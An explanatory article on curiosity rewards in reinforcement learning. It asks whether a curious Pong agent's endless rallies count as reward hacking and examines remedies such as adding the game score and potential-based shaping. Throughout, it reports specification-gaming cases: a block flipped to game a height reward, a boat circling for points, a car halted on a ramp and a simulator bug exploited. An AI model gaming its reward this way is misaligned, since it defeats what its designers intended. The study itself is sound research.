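Hou and colleagues first tried this on images of handwritten digits, where one image always led to the same next image and another led to a random one. The LPM reward for both fell to zero after about 150 training steps. Another method, which subtracts an estimate of the randomness, took about 400 steps, and until then it would have drawn an agent towards the random images.

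Agents then explored a 3D maze with 2,176 possible positions. LPM agents visited 1,434 of them when one wall showed random pixels, and 1,340 when one action replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. Across these two versions and a noise-free one, LPM agents visited an average of 7.6% more positions than agents using the next best method. In the noise-free maze, though, agents rewarded for observations unlike those in memory visited 1,276 positions, slightly more than the LPM agents' roughly 1,269.

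The cost of avoiding noise was clearer in MountainCar, a simple driving task. The researchers measured how much of the range of positions and speeds each agent covered, with and without an action that produced random observations:

| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error, inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

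The method in the last row is closest to the 2018 curiosity reward. It beat LPM easily in the clean version, but its performance collapsed in the noisy one. The scores are averages of five runs, and LPM's varied a lot between runs, so its lead over disagreement under noise is uncertain.

With the game score added, LPM did best in four of six Atari comparisons. A noise-producing action lowered its score by 3.9% in *Space Invaders* and 4.7% in *Up'n Down*. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, LPM started scoring within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for RND.

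Blad and colleagues question whether to measure falling error, because a network can learn something useful while its error stays flat. Their reward measures how strongly an observation affects the weights that are already changing in a consistent direction. Noise pushes the weights in directions that cancel out over time. In an image-labelling test, plain curiosity heavily favored the group with the most random labels, while their method sampled all the groups almost evenly. Their method also solved the six-room task, where prediction error had stopped helping.

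### Would these rewards end the rallies?

The experiments above measured scores, coverage and prediction error, not the length of Pong rallies, so what follows is inference.

If long rallies are surprising because fast balls are new, all these rewards should encourage them at first. RND rewards rare screens, the five models' predictions should differ in a situation they have hardly seen, and predictions of that situation have plenty of room to improve. These rewards would fade with practice, but so would the original curiosity reward. On this reading, the Pong agent didn't have the noisy-TV problem that the remedies solve.

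Remedies for the noisy-TV problem would make more difference if the model could never predict the angle of a shot. The critic would learn to subtract the remaining error, and learning progress would fall to about zero. Disagreement should also fall, provided the five models converge on the same average angle. If they are too weak to fit the bounce, they might converge on different wrong predictions, and disagreement would persist. The penalty for unlearnable variation could even discourage hits, but not while hits led to fast balls that the agent could still learn about.

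RND differs slightly because it rewards novelty in the screen itself, including the scoreboard. A forward model can easily predict that a score of 10 will become 11. But if an agent has never had more than 10 points, a screen showing 11 is new, so RND would give it a small reward for winning the next point. The digits take up little of the picture and soon become familiar, so I wouldn't expect this reward to make it a strong player.

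When the reward for rallying disappears, no reward for winning replaces it, so an agent that has already learned to rally may keep rallying.

A better test would therefore be to train new agents from scratch, some with the 2018 reward and some with disagreement or learning progress, and compare how their rallies grow. If the rallies grew just as long under all three rewards, unpredictable hits would be an unlikely explanation. If they grew long only under the 2018 reward, the noisy-TV explanation would look much stronger.

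## Is it reward hacking, and does adding the game score cure it?

Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, means earning a high reward without doing what the designer wanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI company DeepMind, defines it as behavior that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of the post's examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over instead.

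If surprise explains the long rallies, the curious Pong agent meets the first half of this definition, because it earned the reward it was trained to earn. The second half is harder to apply because it depends on what the researchers wanted the agent to do.

### What was the agent supposed to do?

Burda and colleagues did not train the agent to win. They used the game score only for evaluation, and they call it "just a proxy for pure exploration" because a game's points may have little to do with how an agent explores. If exploration was the goal, the long rallies may count as a success, and the paper lists rally-making among the useful behaviors.

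But in the same paper, Burda and colleagues present curiosity as a way around hand-made rewards. They mainly found that curiosity and game scores agree surprisingly often, and they say their wider goal is to improve performance on "a task of interest". By that standard, the substitute reward diverges from the goal in Pong.

"Reward hacking" is a poor description of the 2018 experiment, but it would be a fair one if somebody used the same reward to try to train a good Pong player, even though the agent would behave the same way. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment and any auxiliary rewards as part of the task specification, so that person would have specified the task badly.

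Even then, playing badly isn't enough. *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018), the post that introduced Krakovna's public list of cases, reserves the term for behaviors that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". If an agent returns every ball because it never learned a winning shot, it is just a limited player, but if it could win and instead sends easy balls to keep the rally going, its behavior is much closer to a hack. The published curves don't show which of these the 2018 agent was doing.

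The curious Pong agent is not among the roughly 60 entries in an April 2024 copy of the list *Specification Gaming Examples*. The list's Pong entry is for the agent of Christiano and colleagues, whose learned reward predictor gave too much credit for hitting the ball back and forth. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) also cites that agent as a case of reward hacking. The label fits that agent better than the curious one, because its predictor was supposed to stand in for the game score and its designers plainly wanted it to win points.

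Pan and colleagues also show what clearer evidence of hacking looks like. They trained agents on nine flawed rewards and tracked both the reward used in training and the one they cared about. In five of the nine cases, the reward they cared about fell as the agents became more capable. In a traffic simulation, for example, they rewarded high average speed instead of short journeys. Small networks learned to merge a car smoothly onto a highway, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp forever because that let the more numerous cars on the highway keep moving.

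In Pong, the score levelled off as the games grew longer. That is a weaker sign of reward hacking than a falling score would be, and the researchers did not report whether the curiosity reward was still rising at the time.

A reward that ignores the score can also work well. Pan and colleagues rewarded agents in the Atari game *Riverraid* for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. The larger networks survived longer and so passed more checkpoints, which earn points. Some agents found a real hack, a simulator bug that kept the plane motionless at the start of the level. Like the agents that flew well, the curious Breakout agent was lucky that the behavior its reward encouraged also scored points.

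### How much must a point be worth?

The obvious remedy is to add the game score back into the reward. Whether this is enough depends on how large the score is compared with the reward for surprise.

In the invented example, a step of rally earns 1 and each of the 20 steps after a point earns 0.2. Ending a point therefore costs the agent 0.8 on each of those 20 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total loss, measured from the moment the point ends, is

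$$0.8\,(1 + 0.99 + \dots + 0.99^{19}) \approx 0.8 \times 18.21 \approx 14.6.$$

The agent benefits from winning a point only if the point is worth more than the surprise from about 14.6 steps of rallying. This threshold does not depend on the length of the rallies.

Researchers usually multiply the curiosity reward by a small coefficient before adding it to the score. If a won point is worth 1 and the coefficient is 0.01, the agent loses only 0.146 in scaled curiosity reward by ending the point, so it should win if it can. It would prefer the endless rally only if the coefficient were above about 0.069.

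This assumes that the agent wins every point. Suppose it wins 60% of them and receives −1 for each one it loses. The average point is worth only $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$, and the highest coefficient at which ending points is still worthwhile drops to about 0.014. If the agent wins half the points or fewer, it gains nothing on average by ending them, and the endless rally is better at any coefficient. Long rallies can therefore improve both the score and the curiosity reward for a weak player. The two rewards conflict once the agent has a reliable winning shot.

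The real amount of surprise per step in Pong is unknown, so the thresholds themselves shouldn't be taken literally.

### What happened when researchers added the score

Burda and colleagues ran a small trial of the combined reward on five Atari games in which points are rare. The reward was the score plus 0.01 times the curiosity reward, and this time the agents did receive the end-of-episode signal. Each result averages three runs of 100 million frames. Burda and colleagues report that curiosity helped in four of the five games, the fifth being *Private Eye*. These are the scores, with standard errors, for all of them except *Freeway*:

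| Game | Score only | Score plus curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| *Gravitar* | 999 ± 221 | 1,165 ± 54 |
| *Venture* | 0 ± 0 | 416 ± 416 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 1,783 ± 692 | 2,505 ± 5 |
| *Private Eye* | 5,020 ± 395 | 3,037 ± 952 |

The evidence for gains in four out of five games is weaker than it sounds. In *Venture*, the standard error equals the average, which means that one of the three runs scored about 1,250 and the other two scored nothing. The 40% drop in *Private Eye* is also uncertain with so few runs. Burda and colleagues say in their appendix that they saw no large difference between the two rewards, probably because they hadn't tuned how to combine them. They included the trial only for completeness.

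Pong was not one of the five games, but it is in a much larger comparison. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, added several exploration bonuses to the score in 60 Atari games. One bonus was the error of a forward model with inverse-dynamics features, essentially one of the 2018 curiosity rewards, with a coefficient of 0.005. The baseline agent had no bonus and explored by occasionally taking a random action. Their Pong scores were:

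| Training frames | Score only | Score plus curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 14.6 | 15.5 |
| 50 million | 19.5 | 19.1 |
| 100 million | 20.1 | 19.6 |
| 200 million | 20.3 | 19.9 |

An average of 19.9 corresponds to winning nearly every game by about 21–1, so a curious agent does learn to win at Pong when the score is included. Ali Taïga and colleagues did not publish rally lengths, and the agent may still have played somewhat longer points than it needed to. The agent without curiosity did just as well, so the curious agent clearly learned to win because of the score.

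Adding the game score didn't prevent poor play in every game. In the racing game *Enduro*, the agent with the curiosity bonus scored 1,727 after 10 million frames, about the same as the baseline. Its score fell to 238 by 100 million frames and 32 by 200 million, while the baseline reached 2,153. Ali Taïga and colleagues warn that bonuses can hurt by "skewing the reward landscape", but they don't explain this collapse. The agent may have learned to seek surprise at the expense of points, or its training may have become unstable for some other reason. Watching it play would be a good first step in investigating the cause.

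The result was the opposite in *Tennis*. The baseline ended with an average score of −0.1 and the curious agent with 2.6, but agents with either of two bonuses for rarely seen screens reached about 23. An exploration bonus can help an agent learn to win a game of rallies, presumably by leading it to try things it would otherwise miss.

Ali Taïga and colleagues found that the bonuses helped a lot in *Montezuma's Revenge*, the game on which they and most other researchers had tuned them, but gave no meaningful advantage across the other games. Retuning two of the bonuses on five other games, including Pong, did not change this. Their results also cast doubt on the details of the 2018 trial. After 200 million frames of *Private Eye*, the curious agent scored slightly more than the baseline, 26,364 to 26,039. In *Gravitar*, where curiosity had seemed to help, the curious agent scored 1,333 and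 the baseline 1,999. The two studies used different learning algorithms, so neither set of results refutes the other, but an untuned bonus evidently isn't dependable.

### A bonus that cannot change the best strategy

Lowering the coefficient until the bad behavior stops takes trial and error, and it may also remove whatever help the bonus gave. Another approach is to design the bonus so that it cannot change which strategies are best.

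The danger is an old one. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent in the boat-racing game *Coast Runners* that got extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track. The designers meant to encourage progress, but the boat circled, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes a simulated bicycle that rode in loops because it earned reward for moving towards a goal and lost nothing for moving away.

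Potential-based reward shaping prevents such loops from paying. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds to the ordinary reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a path of $N$ steps, the discounted total of these additions is

$$\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} \gamma^n \bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{n+1}) - \Phi(s_n)\bigr) = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

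The intermediate potentials cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ is fixed before the agent acts. In a task that never ends, the final term shrinks to zero as long as the potentials are bounded. In a task that ends, the designer can set the final potential to zero. The agent therefore can't gain anything overall by pursuing the added rewards, and the best strategies don't change.

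In Pong, for example, the potential could be 0 when the ball is at the agent's paddle and 5 when it is at the opponent's. Ignoring the discount, the agent would gain 5 as the ball crossed the court and lose 5 as it came back, so a long rally would earn no more than a short one.

Ordinary curiosity works differently. Its reward is never negative, so the ball's return journey doesn't cancel any of the reward from its outward journey. The reward for the same screen also changes as the forward model learns, whereas $\Phi(s)$ is fixed.

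Curiosity can be forced into the formula, but the guarantee still fails. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) points out that any reward $F_t$ equals $U_t - \gamma U_{t+1}$, where $U_t$ is the return from that reward from time $t$ onwards. This is the potential-based form with $\Phi_t = -U_t$. The guarantee relies on $-\Phi_0$ being a constant, but here it equals $U_0$, the agent's entire curiosity return, which the agent can increase by prolonging a rally.

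### Paying the curiosity back

Forbes and colleagues solve this with a simple piece of bookkeeping. The agent receives its curiosity reward as usual until the last step of the episode, when it has to pay everything back. The deduction on that step is

$$F'_{N-1} = -\sum_{n=0}^{N-2} \gamma^{\,n+1-N} F_n.$$

The factor $\gamma^{n+1-N}$ increases the later deduction to offset the agent's discounting of it. If the agent earns 1 on each of the first two steps of a three-step episode, and $\gamma = 0.99$, the deduction on the third is about 2.03. Discounted to the start of the episode, the rewards and the deduction each total 1.99.

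Forbes and colleagues prove that this leaves the best strategies unchanged as long as the intrinsic reward at each step doesn't depend on the agent's later actions. Forward-model error and random network distillation both meet this condition, but a reward for "empowerment", which measures how much influence the agent could have over its future, generally doesn't.

With the simple version, an agent may learn to avoid the end of an episode, because curiosity rewards are positive and the deduction comes all at once. This would be a particular problem in Pong, where the deduction would come with the winning point. To correct the bias, a normalised version subtracts the average recent curiosity reward at every step, so that no step, including the last, is good or bad on average.

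The main experiment used a small grid world, DoorKey, in which the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It earned 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. The intrinsic reward was not forward-model error but a simpler bonus for positions that the agent had seldom visited in the current episode. These are the results with the weakest and strongest bonuses that Forbes and colleagues tried (they also used different discount factors, so only comparisons within a column are fair):

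| Reward | Weak bonus: steps to converge | Weak bonus: final episode length | Strong bonus: steps to converge | Strong bonus: final episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 2.95 million | 35.9 | never | 634.8 |
| Ordinary bonus | 1.46 million | 37.3 | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Paid-back bonus | 2.29 million | 37.1 | never | 634.7 |
| Paid-back, normalised | 1.67 million | 36.4 | 1.26 million | 51.2 |

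With the strong bonus, the normalised method learned nearly five times as fast as the ordinary bonus and found shorter routes. The unnormalised method has the same theoretical guarantee but failed completely. The guarantee is about which strategies are best, and an agent may never find them. With the weak bonus, the ordinary reward was slightly faster, and the agent with no bonus ended up with the shortest routes.

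Forbes and colleagues then used random network distillation in a task where the agent walks along a cliff to a goal. The task is easy enough to learn without a bonus, and the ordinary bonus distracted the agent so much that it never reached the goal. The unnormalised version also failed, but the normalised one matched the agent that had no bonus. On a much longer cliff, the normalised agent did significantly better than the agent without a bonus, but none of the agents learned to reach the goal reliably.

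Pong would be harder for this method because its episodes are long. At 80 steps per point, as in the invented example, even a 21–0 game lasts 1,680 steps. To cancel a curiosity reward of 1 from the first step, the deduction at the end would have to be $0.99^{-1679}$, or more than 20 million. Any learning algorithm would probably work poorly with a deduction that large.

Deducting curiosity rewards sooner may help. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) prove in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* that the deductions can come at any time, as long as each reward is deducted exactly once and never before the agent receives it. Each deduction must also be increased to offset discounting. In Pong, each reward could be deducted after 100 steps, or at the end of the game if that came sooner, and the deduction would then be at most 2.7 times the original reward. But a shorter delay makes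 it easier for the agent to learn that curiosity brings no net reward, and it may stop exploring before it has learned to win.

None of this could have changed the 2018 result without changing the experiment. The reward in that experiment did not include the score, so a curiosity bonus that always cancels out would have made every way of playing Pong equally rewarding, including standing still.
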